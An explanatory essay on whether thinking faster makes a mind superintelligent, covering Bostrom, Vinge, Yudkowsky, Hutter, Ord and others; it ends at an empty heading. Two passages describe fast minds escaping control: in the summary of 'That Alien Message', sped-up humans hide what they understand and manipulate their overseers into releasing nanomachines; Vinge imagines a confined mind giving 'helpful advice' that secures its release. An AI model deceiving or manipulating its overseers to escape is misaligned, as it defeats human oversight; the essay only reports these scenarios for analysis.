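# Does Thinking Faster Make a Mind Superintelligent? Speed, Knowledge and New Ideas

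## What it means for a mind to be faster

A speed superintelligence is a system that can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), where the simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a working software copy of a brain running on fast hardware. Suppose a copy of one person's brain runs 10,000 times faster than the original. It knows what that person knew, reasons the same way and makes the same mistakes, but it does more than a year of thinking every hour. It would finish its work sooner, but it is much less clear that it would make discoveries the person could not have made with enough patience and a long enough life. People disagree about this when they ask whether speed alone makes a mind superintelligent.

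### The speed-up factor

One number does most of the arithmetic. The speed-up factor, k, is how many hours of thinking the fast mind gets while a human gets one, so that

thinking time = k × clock time.

Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* quotes a passage in which Bostrom considers an emulation at two values of the speedup factor k. At 10,000, the emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. The thesis is a fair estimate, since a four-hour afternoon would give the emulation 40,000 hours of thinking, or about four and a half years without sleep. At a million, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. An eight-hour day would give it eight million hours, or a little over 900 years of unbroken thought. A human scholar working 2,000 hours a year would need 4,000 years to put in as many hours, so Bostrom's round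 figure is modest if anything.

Those calculations apply only to thinking. In the same passage, a friend drops a teacup, and the fast mind (k is again 10,000) watches it fall towards the carpet for several hours, with time to order a replacement, read a couple of papers and take a nap. A fall from table height lasts about 0.4 seconds, so the wait would be closer to an hour, but the passage is right that the cup falls no faster than before. Sandberg (2018) observes in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* that speeding up is always relative, meaning that more events of one kind happen for each event of another kind. If everything sped up equally, there would be no change.

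To a fast mind, much of the world therefore seems slower. Sandberg puts the speed of signals in optical fibre at roughly 70 per cent of the speed of light, so a message from London to New York and back takes about 53 milliseconds. That feels like about nine minutes to a mind at k = 10,000, and nearly fifteen hours at k = 1,000,000. Vision also gets worse, because an eye that samples the scene 10,000 times as often collects a ten-thousandth of the light in each sample, which makes the picture dim and noisy. A *bottleneck* is a step that faster thinking does not shorten and that therefore limits the whole process.

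How large k could get is uncertain. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on the subject, gives his estimate that digital components can run about ten million times faster than neurons and that signals between them can travel about two million times faster. Neither ratio gives the value of k, because a processor may need many operations to imitate one neuron for one moment, and a brain has tens of billions of neurons working at once. An emulation could therefore run far slower than its components, or even slower than the brain it copies.

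### Three forms of superintelligence

Speed is one of three ways Bostrom thinks a mind could be superintelligent. A *collective superintelligence* is a system of many smaller minds whose joint performance far exceeds that of present minds or groups. Adding members or organising them better improves it. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice. Bostrom compares this difference in quality to the gap between humans and other animals, or between people who have a certain cognitive capability and people who lack it. The guide compares the three forms to the ways a baker can improve, which are baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones.

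*Superintelligence 5* also doubts that the collective form adds much of its own. A group has to divide its task and spend effort on communication, and it cannot finish a single piece of work as quickly as one fast mind can. A comparable speed superintelligence should therefore do at least as well at anything the group can do. The guide considers one possible exception, that groups combine people with different knowledge and approaches, and replies that a single fast system could use different approaches at different times. But the system would need to have those approaches, and an emulation of one person would not acquire a chemist's training or a historian's habits just by running quickly, though it would have plenty of time to study.

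Each form suits some tasks better than others. Speed helps with long chains of dependent steps, and a collective is better suited to work that splits into independent pieces. Bostrom calls the tasks a form can already do its *direct reach*. Its *indirect reach* also includes what it could do after building the other forms. Bostrom thinks all three forms have equal indirect reach, because each could eventually produce the others. The fast emulation, for example, might spend a few thousand years of its own time on neuroscience and computer science, design a better mind than itself, and give that mind the hard problem.

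Designing a mind better than one's own is itself a discovery, and possibly a very difficult one. If the fast mind can make it, then speed is eventually enough, however limited that mind's direct reach. But if the design depends on an idea that would not occur to this mind however long it thought, then the equality of indirect reach fails, for exactly the reason sceptics about speed would give. We therefore cannot use that equality as a premise against them.

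### Four meanings of speed

Some of the disagreement arises because "faster" can refer to at least four quantities. *Serial speed* is how quickly one line of thought proceeds, step after dependent step; k measures this. *Throughput* is the total thinking that all copies do per hour, however slow each one is. The third quantity is the computation used for each answer, called *test-time compute* in trained AI models to distinguish it from the computation used for training. The *calendar rate of progress* is the number of results that arrive in a year.

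Any one of these can rise while the others stay put. Imagine a company that runs ten emulated chemists at human speed to find a better battery electrolyte. Each chemist puts one day of thought into each proposal. The laboratory can test only one proposal a month, so there is always a queue, and one test in twelve succeeds, which gives the company one usable electrolyte a year. Now change one thing at a time:

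| Arrangement | Serial speed | Throughput (chemist-days of thought per day) | Thought per proposal (chemist-days) | Usable electrolytes per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1× | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| One chemist at ten times the speed replaces the ten | 10× | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| A hundred chemists at human speed | 1× | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten days of thought per proposal | 1× | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Tests take a week instead of a month | 1× | 10 | 1 | about 4 |

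The row with ten days of thought is based on the assumption that longer deliberation leaves the success rate at one in twelve. If better-considered proposals succeed more often, the calendar rate rises too, but whether they do can't be settled by definition.

Serial speed and throughput are the easiest pair to confuse, because for some tasks they are interchangeable. Sandberg uses the example of adding up N numbers. A single processor needs about N steps. N processors can add the numbers in pairs at the same time, then add the partial sums in pairs, and so on, which takes about log N rounds. For 1,024 numbers, that is ten rounds instead of 1,023 additions. Calculating the paths of three bodies that attract one another can't be split up this way, because each position depends on the one before. The general test compares the total amount of computation, T, with the *critical path*, C, which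 is the longest chain of steps in which each needs the result of the last. Extra processors save time when C is much smaller than T, but they can't finish the job in fewer than C steps. Beyond that point, only faster steps help. A thousand copies of a mathematician have a thousand times the throughput of one, but they may be little better than one at a proof that is a single long chain of dependent lemmas.

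Inferring the calendar rate of progress from serial speed causes more trouble. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* objects to Bostrom on this ground. An early superintelligence might absorb a library very quickly, but the pace of AI progress depends on the time between one version of a system and the next, more capable one. Reading speed doesn't indicate how soon researchers will learn to build the system in the first place. The delays also differ between parts of the process. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes a loop in which AI improves software (including ways to use computation when answering) from loops in which AI designs better chips or helps to build more of them. The software loop has the shortest lag, which is the time it takes to train a new model. Chip production has the longest because it requires building factories.

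### Knowledge, recombination and missing ideas

People who doubt that speed is enough usually think discovery also needs something else, and Charles Darwin's theory of natural selection illustrates each of the main candidates.

*Domain knowledge* is the facts, methods and recognised patterns that belong to one field. Darwin had a great deal of it from years of dissecting barnacles, learning from pigeon breeders, and studying how species were distributed across islands. *Recombination* is making a new idea by joining existing ones, often from separate fields. In 1838 Darwin read Thomas Malthus's essay on population, a work of political economy which argued that human numbers tend to outrun the food supply. He combined this with what he knew about variation and concluded that if animals too produce more young than can live, those with a useful difference will survive more often and pass it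 on.

A *missing idea* is a concept or hypothesis that is needed to solve a problem but that no available source states. When Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, he had no good account of inheritance. Many naturalists supposed that offspring blend their parents' traits, in which case a useful variation would be diluted within a few generations. The missing idea was that parents pass on traits in discrete units. Gregor Mendel first published it in 1866, after about eight years of crossing pea plants.

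A Darwin who thought 10,000 times faster (k = 10,000) could have read the literature on barnacles and got to Malthus within a day. It is hard to say whether he would also have thought of discrete inheritance, and to test it he would still have had to wait for pea plants to grow. The line between recombining known ideas and supplying a missing one is also blurry. Mendel had studied physics and mathematics in Vienna, and his idea could be described as plant breeding joined to the habit of counting combinations. Someone who thinks that all new ideas are recombinations will say that the missing idea was only a connection nobody had made.

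### How the question arose

The modern discussion starts with the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, an essay later writers usually date to 1965, Good (1966) imagined a machine that far surpasses every human in every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, and Good called the resulting runaway an intelligence explosion. In a passage quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, he guesses that computers would pulse perhaps a million times faster than the brain, but that an ultraintelligent machine would probably still need to be "ultraparallel". In another, he says people are more imaginative than machines but slower and less accurate at routine calculation.

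Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the mathematical theory of induction, made a runaway argument about speed in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985). He reasoned that artificial computer scientists would shorten the time in which computing power doubles. But he thought a machine would need more than computing power. The expert systems of his day, he wrote, depended on knowing many facts in a particular field, and a general theory of problem solving would also have to cover how to devise and test new concepts. In an afterthought, he preferred two experts in the same head to two in the same room, because scientists who can only talk to each other have very poor access to each other's non-verbal concepts.

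The science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, called fast thinking "weak superhumanity" and reserved "strong superhumanity" for something more than a sped-up human-equivalent mind. He illustrated the distinction with a dog's mind run at very high speed. He thought that most speculation about superintelligence rested on the weak kind. David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, brought the matter into academic philosophy and separated Good's intelligence explosion from Solomonoff's speed explosion, either of which could in principle happen without the other. Chalmers also took speed and intelligence to be conceptually independent, so that an increase in speed alone is not an increase in intelligence. He acknowledges that this is an assumption, and someone who thinks speed is enough could reject it.

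Bostrom had leaned towards quality some years before the book. In a short essay also titled *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) called human brain power arguably the chief rate-limiting factor in the development of civilisation. In the text that Edge published, he listed faster processing first among the machines' advantages, as the most obvious one, then said that better architectures and learning algorithms might be even more important.

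Five views differ mainly on whether more thinking time produces better answers, and whether wide reading can yield ideas that nobody has written down. The first is that speed is enough, because a human-level mind with a large enough k would reach any discovery that humans could reach, and would use its centuries of extra thinking time to build whatever better mind it needed. The second, illustrated by Vinge's dog, is that speed leaves the quality of thought unchanged, so a mind that cannot form a certain thought will only fail to form it sooner. The third is that knowledge matters most, both the expert's command of one field and the links between fields, and that a fast mind without it would mostly reason quickly from too little information. The fourth is that breakthroughs depend on missing ideas, which neither reading nor calculation supplies. The fifth is that experiments and other people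 limit the rate of progress, so even a mind of unlimited speed would spend nearly all its time waiting for results.

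## The view that speed is enough

People who think speed is enough point out that human-level minds made every scientific discovery so far, all thinking at ordinary speed and most with only a few decades to work. If such minds could find calculus, natural selection and general relativity, they argue, then discoveries like these don't require a better kind of mind. A mind of the same kind that did 10,000 years of thinking every calendar year should therefore find whatever comes next. But those discoveries came from thousands of people with different training, so the argument depends heavily on whether a copy of just one of them could make up for that variety by studying.

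### Time to learn everything else

A fast mind that lacks some piece of knowledge can learn it. An ordinary book has about 90,000 words, which a person reading 250 words a minute finishes in six hours. At a speed-up factor of k = 10,000, those six hours take 2.16 seconds of clock time. Ten million books, about what a very large research library holds, would take 250 days, which the reader would experience as nearly 7,000 years of reading without breaks. Five years of full-time doctoral study come to about 10,000 hours, or one hour of clock time, so an emulation that knew no chemistry could become a trained chemist in about an hour and a trained historian in about another.

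In *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 reading-group discussion of Bostrom's chapter, one participant imagined everybody thinking just ten times faster. Many people, the participant predicted, would earn degrees in medicine, law and business and learn ten languages. Project leaders would need fewer specialists because they would know those fields themselves. The participant expected other people to spend the extra time on video games and soap operas, and wasn't sure how many more of them could write a coherent 100-page document.

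*Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* offers a precedent for speed changing what is possible. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests each variation in the world. Humans can run "what ifs" in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that running such simulations much faster still would take us into a regime as different from the human past as we are from the lower animals. The analogy is good, but human thought differs from natural selection in method as well as speed. Natural selection keeps what survives from blind variation, while a person chooses which possibilities to imagine. Selection running a thousand times faster still wouldn't plan anything, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the human advantage comes from speed.

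The main objection to the argument from time is that time doesn't guarantee learning. Someone who read ten million books would forget almost all of them. Practice improves a skill when the learner can find out what went wrong, which is easy in chess and much harder in judging which research project will prove useful in twenty years. Nobody has seen a human mind work for 7,000 years, either. The longest careers last about seventy, so the argument depends on a hundredfold extrapolation, and the mind might get worse or stop improving.

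Defenders can reply that the fast mind can keep notes, build an index and reread any book in two seconds, so it doesn't have to rely on its own memory. It could even spend a century working out how to study. This deals fairly well with forgetting, but less well with noticing that a remark in one book bears on a puzzle in another, because an index helps people find things they already know to look for.

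Another possible objection is historical. A participant in the reading group claimed, from an unpublished count of significant advances, that the number of scientists probably grew by three or four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000 while recognised major advances stayed roughly level. If a thousand times more thinking produced no more breakthroughs, a fast mind might not produce more either. The participant's explanation was that researchers have limited attention, so most results go unread. One mind that read everything would avoid that problem, so on this explanation the history supports the case for speed. Another participant thought earlier scientists had already made the easier discoveries. In that case a fast mind would face the same hard problems as everyone else, but would have longer to spend on them.

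### Getting more from the same evidence

Books contain only what people have worked out. In the short story *That Alien Message*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) argues that far more could be worked out from the evidence itself.

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and potential Einsteins are one in a thousand. One night the stars start to flicker, one each second, becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. The flickering stops after about six weeks, having delivered 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte. The bits form a grid of 512 by 256 cells with 32 bits in each. The best minds on Earth study the grid for ten years and are left with two theories. One is that it is a flat picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. The other is that it encodes a cellular automaton, a pattern whose cells change according to fixed rules.

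Then a second grid arrives. Its first 128 bits fit the five-dimensional theory if the objects in it have moved slightly, and look nothing like what the automaton theories predicted. A third grid, ten years after the second, shows how the movement changes and forces a major correction. The fifth looks almost exactly as people expect. The grids are frames of a video sent by aliens whose computer simulates our universe. The decade between frames is only a moment for the aliens.

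Millennia later, humans realise that the aliens are trying to teach them the word for "rock", and decide to hide how much they have understood. They talk their way onto the aliens' network, read some of their physics papers, solve their equivalent of protein folding, and trick someone into mixing the vials that start a line of nanomachines. All this takes three alien days, or half a billion human years, which makes k about 60 billion, 60,000 times the higher of the two values Bostrom considers for an emulation.

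Yudkowsky argues that a few observations can support a great deal. He accepts that one extra bit of data can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities. Even so, half a megabyte of data with no redundancy could in principle pick out one possibility from 2 to the power of 4,194,304, whereas the basic laws of physics, written as a computer program, might take only a few thousand bits. His ideal is Solomonoff induction, a formal method that considers every computable hypothesis, gives simpler ones more weight, and updates them all on the data. He concludes that Einstein came nowhere near using his evidence efficiently, and says that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would have general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame of a falling apple.

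A computational physicist who writes as titotal argued against that last claim in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). The first few frames rule out a great deal, but later ones mostly repeat the same information, so counting raw bits exaggerates how much the video contains. The video would even seem to be evidence against Newton's theory. Two apples falling side by side don't visibly move towards each other, because the attraction between them is about two trillionths of a newton, some ten billion times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze. Several simpler theories fit the footage, such as that the ground pulls on everything equally or that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation needs an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. To measure the attraction between two masses,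 Henry Cavendish had to build special equipment and shield it from draughts. At the end of the post, titotal reveals that its pictures of the apple and the grass were computer graphics, made with software that had no law of gravitation in it, so nobody could have deduced one from them.

Yudkowsky claimed only that relativity would be under consideration, perhaps behind Newton's theory. That doesn't satisfy titotal, because anyone can write down equations, and what matters is whether the frames give a reason to believe them. I think titotal is right about the apple. But a real fast mind would start from the whole published record of experiments, not from three frames, and titotal accepts that an AI could work through the same information far faster than people did.

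General relativity shows how much speed might matter. Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry in 1854, and in 1859 Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit drifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows. Einstein explained the drift in 1915, after about eight years of work on the theory. At k = 10,000, a mind would do eight years of work in seven hours. Some of the evidence and much of the mathematics had been available for half a century, and a fast mind might have used that time better than people did. But it would also have needed Einstein's idea that a person falling freely feels no gravity, which is not contained in any table of planetary positions.

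The story doesn't isolate the effect of speed either. Its last line gives two reasons why the aliens lost: the humans "were smarter than them, and thought faster". The story also suggests that the aliens' Einsteins may be on a level with our undergraduates. Yudkowsky makes a good case that a better mind with more time could get much more from the same data, but he doesn't show that a mind no better than the aliens' would have done so with more time alone.

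### Carrying out any computation by hand

According to one argument from the theory of computation, better minds differ from others only in speed and memory. In 1936 Alan Turing described a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of simple rules. He showed that one such machine, now called a universal Turing machine, can imitate any other, given a description of it. Most computer scientists accept that it can carry out any step-by-step procedure. A person with a pencil and enough paper can do everything the machine does. So if a brain is a physical system that a computer could simulate, that person could also carry out, step by step, the thinking of any superior mind. The superior mind would finish sooner and use less paper, but those are differences in speed and memory.

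The physicist David Deutsch defends a related view. He argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast that only hardware and software could limit what a mind can do, and that humans and artificial general intelligences therefore have the same range. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, questioned whether we can extend the memory and speed of a human brain at will. His doubt is fair for brains but weaker for emulations, because their owners could buy more hardware.

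In his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch goes further and claims that people can explain anything that has an explanation. An AI would be a "universal explainer" too, so it would not differ from us in kind. In a forum discussion, *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, one participant makes the good point that as a small child he could have learned to do every operation a computer does without knowing why he was doing any of it. If he had forgotten a step, he couldn't have worked it out again. Another participant replies that Deutsch isn't claiming that computing a thing amounts to understanding it. This is right, but then the theorem about Turing machines doesn't establish Deutsch's claim about explanation, which needs a separate argument.

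Members of the 2014 reading group raised two problems with the pencil-and-paper argument. One is that people make mistakes. A participant who had once imitated a Turing machine for a class thought even a huge team would struggle with the task. If someone gets 5 per cent of steps wrong, the chance of a hundred correct steps in a row is about 0.6 per cent. Another participant answered that we can design procedures to tolerate errors. For example, if the person does every step nine times and takes the majority answer, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of getting all hundred steps right rises to about 99.7 per cent. This takes nine times as long, but a fast enough mind could still finish quickly.

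The other, much more serious problem is that somebody has to find the right procedure before anyone can follow it. One participant said that a monkey with an extremely fast Turing machine might know that it wants unlimited bananas but would have no idea how to use the machine to get them. Speed helps little if the search is blind, because every extra bit in a program's length doubles the number of possible programs. A mind that runs a million times faster can search through programs only about 20 bits longer in the same time, which is less than three characters of text.

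People guide their searches by borrowing methods from similar problems, trying easy cases first and noticing when they are getting closer. A fast mind would do this too, and would have much longer to do it in, but its success would depend on how good its guesses were as well as how many it made. Sorting, a well-known example from computing, shows how much one good idea can help. A simple way of sorting n items takes about n² steps, and better methods take about n log n. For a million items, that is a trillion steps against 20 million, a 50,000-fold difference. A mind with k = 10,000 that knew only the simple method would therefore take longer than an ordinary person who knew the better one, if each step took the same amount of thought, and the gap would grow with the length of the list.

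Deutsch might agree with some of this. He follows Karl Popper in holding that scientific theories are "bold conjectures" which evidence can test but can't produce, as the editor explains in the introduction to Deutsch (2019), *Beyond Reward and Punishment*. On that account, more time allows more conjectures and more criticism of each one, but doesn't guarantee that the right one will turn up. Universality does establish that a patient human could in principle carry out any computation. This rules out the most extreme claims about minds we could never imitate, but it doesn't give us a way to find the computation we want.

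### Faster researchers and the next doubling

So far k has stayed fixed. But a fast mind might work on making computers faster, and so raise its own k. Solomonoff built a simple model of this, which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, restates. Suppose that human researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, and that programs of equal ability, running on those computers, then take over the research. The first doubling takes them two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of thinking takes one calendar year, the next takes six months, and so on. The total time in years is

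S = 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ...

Halving every term gives S/2 = 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ..., which is the same series without its first term. So S/2 = S − 2, and S = 4. After four years the researchers would have completed infinitely many doublings.

| Doublings completed | Speed of the researchers | Time left before the four-year mark | Time allowed for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 4 years | 2 years |
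| 1 | 2× | 2 years | 1 year |
| 5 | 32× | 46 days | 23 days |
| 10 | 1,024× | 34 hours | 17 hours |
| 20 | about 1,000,000× | 2 minutes | 1 minute |

The model becomes hard to believe in the last row, because the researchers would have one minute to design a new generation of chips, manufacture them and move onto them.

The model also assumes that each doubling needs the same amount of thought, but in practice later ones usually need more. A physicist in the 2014 reading group described this happening with graphene. The first experiments were simple enough that many people could have done them, but each later one was much more complicated than the last. If every doubling needs 1.5 times as much thought as the one before, the series becomes 2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + ..., which adds up to eight years instead of four. If every doubling needs twice as much thought, the extra difficulty exactly cancels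 the extra speed, so each doubling takes two years and there is no runaway.

The roboticist Hans Moravec found that the speed-up doesn't have to be exponential for machines to reach infinite speed in a finite time. Suppose the nth generation of machines is n² times faster than the first. The cycles then take 2, 1/2, 2/9, 1/8 years and so on, which add up to about 3.3 years. But if the nth generation is only n times faster, the cycles take 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2 years and so on. That sum grows without limit, so the machines would keep improving but never reach infinite speed.

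Ord turned this into a general theorem. Let A be some measure of ability, and let the generation time, T, be how long one trip round the improvement cycle takes. Ability goes to infinity within a finite time only if two conditions hold together:

- the generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + ... add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many cycles fit in before some date
- the gains in A from all those cycles add up to more than any finite amount.

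If only finitely many cycles of improvement fit in before a given date, and each adds a finite amount of ability, then ability on that date is finite, however large each gain is. If infinitely many cycles fit in and their gains add up without limit, ability passes every level before that date.

In one of Ord's examples, generation times shrink as 1/n and each cycle multiplies A by 2 to the power of A. A grows extremely fast but never becomes infinite, because the total time for all the cycles, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., is infinite. In another example, generation times shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and the nth cycle adds only 1/n to A. Here A does become infinite, but if the first cycle takes a year, this takes about a hundred years. The theorem is therefore about whether growth ever becomes infinite, and a process that fails this test could easily change the world sooner than one that passes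 it.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making process may take decades, and better methods for the main stage of training an AI model take months. Some cycles take only seconds, such as an AI agent rewriting the software that surrounds it and manages its work. But the very short cycles improve only a small part of the whole, and they soon run out of improvements if everything else stays as it was. For each kind of cycle, Ord expects some minimum time that has to pass before an improvement can happen. (How far experiments in particular set that minimum is a question for later.)

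Once generation time reaches its minimum, a fixed percentage gain per cycle produces ordinary exponential growth. Ord considers this quite plausible. He expects growth to speed up while the cycles are getting shorter, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off. Even a constant tenfold speed-up of AI research would produce a decade of progress every year, which he thinks would bring many of the same dangers.

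What A measures is a bigger problem for the view that speed is enough. In Solomonoff's model, A is the speed of computers, and in several recent models it is how efficiently AI systems use computation. Ord observes that such models describe an explosion of labour and leave out intelligence. He also doubts that unlimited computation would make systems built and trained with current methods good at everything, since much recent progress has come from training on tasks where a program can check the answer. Faster researchers might well produce much faster researchers, but getting from there to a mind that can solve any problem would still require the earlier arguments to work.

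### How fast could a mind run?

Bostrom's ratio of ten million between chips and neurons compares a processor that completes about two billion cycles a second with a neuron that fires at most about 200 times a second. How much of that difference an emulation could use depends on how often it has to update each neuron. Suppose it has to do so once per millisecond of simulated time. At k = 10,000, it has 100 nanoseconds for each update, which is 300 cycles of a 3-gigahertz chip and enough time for light to travel 30 metres. Neighbouring parts of the simulated brain would have to be close together, but a machine the size of a room might manage it. At k = 1,000,000, it has one nanosecond for each update, which is three cycles and enough time for light to travel 30 centimetres. It is very hard to see how conventional chips could finish an update in so few cycles.

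Waiting for faster chips may not help much. Clock speeds rose quickly until the early 2000s and have stayed at a few gigahertz since, mainly because faster switching produces more heat than designers can remove. Computers have kept improving because manufacturers put more processors side by side, which increases throughput much more than serial speed.

Language models face a similar limit. They usually write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token must pass through every layer of the network in order before the next can start. Adding chips speeds up a single answer until passing data between them takes longer than the calculation. As a rough guide, commercial services run large models at fifty to a few hundred tokens a second, and some models on specialised chips exceed a thousand. A hundred tokens a second is about 4,500 English words a minute, which is 18 times the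 reading speed in the library example and 30 times the pace of ordinary speech. A thousand tokens a second is 180 times that reading speed and 300 times the pace of speech.

A model reads faster than it writes because it can process most of a long document in parallel. At 10,000 tokens a second, it would read a 90,000-word book in about 12 seconds, or 1,800 times faster than a person.

k varies with the task, so none of these ratios is its true value. A model may write several pages of working to reach something a person sees at a glance, or answer in one line a question that would take a person an afternoon. For a long chain of reasoning where each step depends on the last, the figures suggest a k in the tens or low hundreds, well short of Bostrom's 10,000. Adding copies is much easier than adding speed. A company with enough chips could run a million copies at k = 50, which would do as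 much thinking per hour as 50 million people who never slept.

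## The view that speed leaves the quality of thought unchanged

The case for speed starts from a human mind, and much of its appeal comes from what humans have already done. Vinge considered a dog's mind instead. If it ran at very high speed, he asked, would "a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" At k = 10,000, those thousand years would take about five weeks. Most people expect that the dog would come to know its surroundings extremely well but still be unable to do arithmetic.

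Vinge still thought speed was useful. He asked readers to imagine living under house arrest, with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. He thought that over a few years the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to release. Three years for the prisoner would be about 95 seconds for the masters. A fast human mind could therefore be dangerous even if its masters were capable of having all the same thoughts.

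He also guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. At k = 1,000,000, two weeks is about 38,000 years of thinking. Elsewhere in the essay he guessed at a much lower limit. He wrote that a mind that stays at the same capacity would look more like "a repeating tape loop than a person" after a few thousand years, which is a day or two of outside time at the same speed.

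### From dogs to people

Set out in steps, the argument from the fast dog runs as follows:

1. Running a mind faster changes when it has each thought, but not which thoughts it has.
2. Some insights would never occur to a dog, however long it lived.
3. So no speed-up would give a dog those insights.
4. Some insights would never occur to a human either, however long the human lived.
5. So no speed-up would give a human those insights.

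The claim about dogs is hard to doubt, although the historical evidence for it is weaker than it looks. People have kept dogs for at least 15,000 years and no dog has picked up arithmetic, but each dog died within about 15 years and passed on almost nothing it had learned, so this history doesn't show what one dog could learn in a thousand years. Better evidence is that a five-year-old child can count to twenty and a twelve-year-old dog can't, though the dog has had more than twice as long to learn. The child's nerve cells don't work much faster than the dog's, but there are far more of them, about 16 billion in the cerebral cortex against roughly half a billion, and they connect differently.

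Defenders of speed can dispute the step from dogs to people. They can reply that humans have crossed a threshold that dogs have not, and that a mind above it can use time to develop new abilities. The human brain has probably changed little in the last 50,000 years, but people began to write only about 5,000 years ago. In 1654 Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat worked out how two gamblers should divide the stakes if they have to abandon a game halfway. Good mathematicians had been getting this wrong for more than a century, but a teenager with no better a brain can now do it in a few minutes after taking a course in probability. On this view, a mind doesn't need to be capable of every thought already if it can invent the tools, such as writing or a new notation, that would make it capable. A dog can't invent those tools, so extra time does little for it.

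The reply is strong, but crossing the threshold for some abilities doesn't guarantee crossing it for all of them. Most people can hold only about four unrelated items in mind at once. Writing gets round this limit when a problem splits into parts small enough to handle separately. But if an insight depended on seeing how forty things fit together at once, a person with excellent notes might check every part and still not see why the whole was true. Something like this happened in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map. Their proof relied on a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases, and many mathematicians complained that it showed that the theorem was true but not why. It is unclear whether there is a deeper reason that humans can't grasp or no deeper reason at all.

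That uncertainty is hard to avoid. Nobody can give a clear example of a thought that humans can't have, because anyone who could state it would have had it. Vinge's argument therefore depends on an analogy with dogs, which can't tell what they are missing. Perhaps people can't either. Vinge added that speeding up a dog's mind might be a different matter if someone had cleverly rewired it first. A dog would need someone else to do the rewiring, but a fast human emulation could study its own brain and try to rewire it unaided.

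### Speeding up the mind, the world or both

Unless its surroundings are sped up too, the fast dog will also receive only five weeks' worth of smells in what it experiences as a thousand years. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who works on the mathematical theory of intelligence, considers an agent that receives information from an environment and acts on it. He asks what happens if both run faster, or if only one does.

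Suppose a doctor gets one test result a day from a laboratory and spends an hour thinking about it. The table shows what happens when different parts of this process run ten times faster.

| What runs ten times faster | Results per day | Thought per result | Effect on the doctor's decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 hour | |
| Doctor and laboratory | 10 | 1 hour | Same quality, ten times as many |
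| Laboratory only | 10 | 6 minutes | Better informed, less carefully reasoned |
| Doctor only | 1 | 10 hours | More carefully reasoned, no better informed |

If an agent and its environment speed up together, only the pace changes, which is Sandberg's point about relative speed. Hutter imagines people living in a simulated world whose owners install faster computers. The inhabitants would notice only if they could see the outside world, where people would seem slower but no less intelligent.

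Speeding up only the environment has the same effect as slowing down the agent. This doesn't necessarily make the agent less intelligent, because it has more information for each decision. Hutter compares this to having slow colleagues answer you sooner, which would let you get more done. But he expects a limit too, since an agent with instant access to all the information in the world would still need computing power to search through it.

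In the remaining case, a speed superintelligence, only the agent runs faster. It gets less information for each hour of its own thinking, but can reflect on each observation for longer. Hutter expects this to improve its decisions, though he thinks there may be a limit to how much anyone can do with little information. With ten hours to think about a blood count, the doctor might consider a rare disease that she would have overlooked in one hour. With a thousand hours she might do hardly any better, because a dozen diseases could produce the same count and only another test can tell them apart.

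This complicates the claim that speed affects only the timing of a mind's thoughts. The claim is true by the doctor's own clock, since she has the same thoughts in the same order as a slower doctor with the same results. But the patient needs a decision by tomorrow morning, and the fast doctor's decision will be better than the slow one's. Someone who knew the two doctors only by those decisions would call the fast one more intelligent.

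Hutter raises the same problem for computer programs, asking whether the faster of two programs is more intelligent if both always give the same output for the same input. Speed is hard to separate from intelligence here because many AI programs are *anytime algorithms*, which can stop at any moment and give the best answer they have found so far. Their answers usually improve the longer they run, so a faster computer tends to give better answers by a fixed deadline.

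How much a program's answers improve with more computation depends on the program. In simple, well-defined problems of search and planning, some programs would find the best possible answer if they had unlimited computation. In more realistic problems, especially those that involve learning, the answers tend to stop improving before they reach the best one. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised, is at the other extreme. It would predict its surroundings by Solomonoff induction, Yudkowsky's ideal for learning from evidence, and choose the actions with the highest expected reward. With infinite computation it would make optimal decisions in any situation, so the only thing it lacks is infinite speed. Hutter concludes that drawing a clear boundary between speed and intelligence is far from trivial.

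Hutter's examples help show where people disagree about fast human minds. Vinge, in his tape loop comparison, guesses that a human mind would level off within a few thousand years, as some programs do. Defenders of the threshold reply are guessing that it would keep improving for much longer, because it can change its own methods. Hutter doesn't settle which of them is right.

### Whether intelligence has a ceiling

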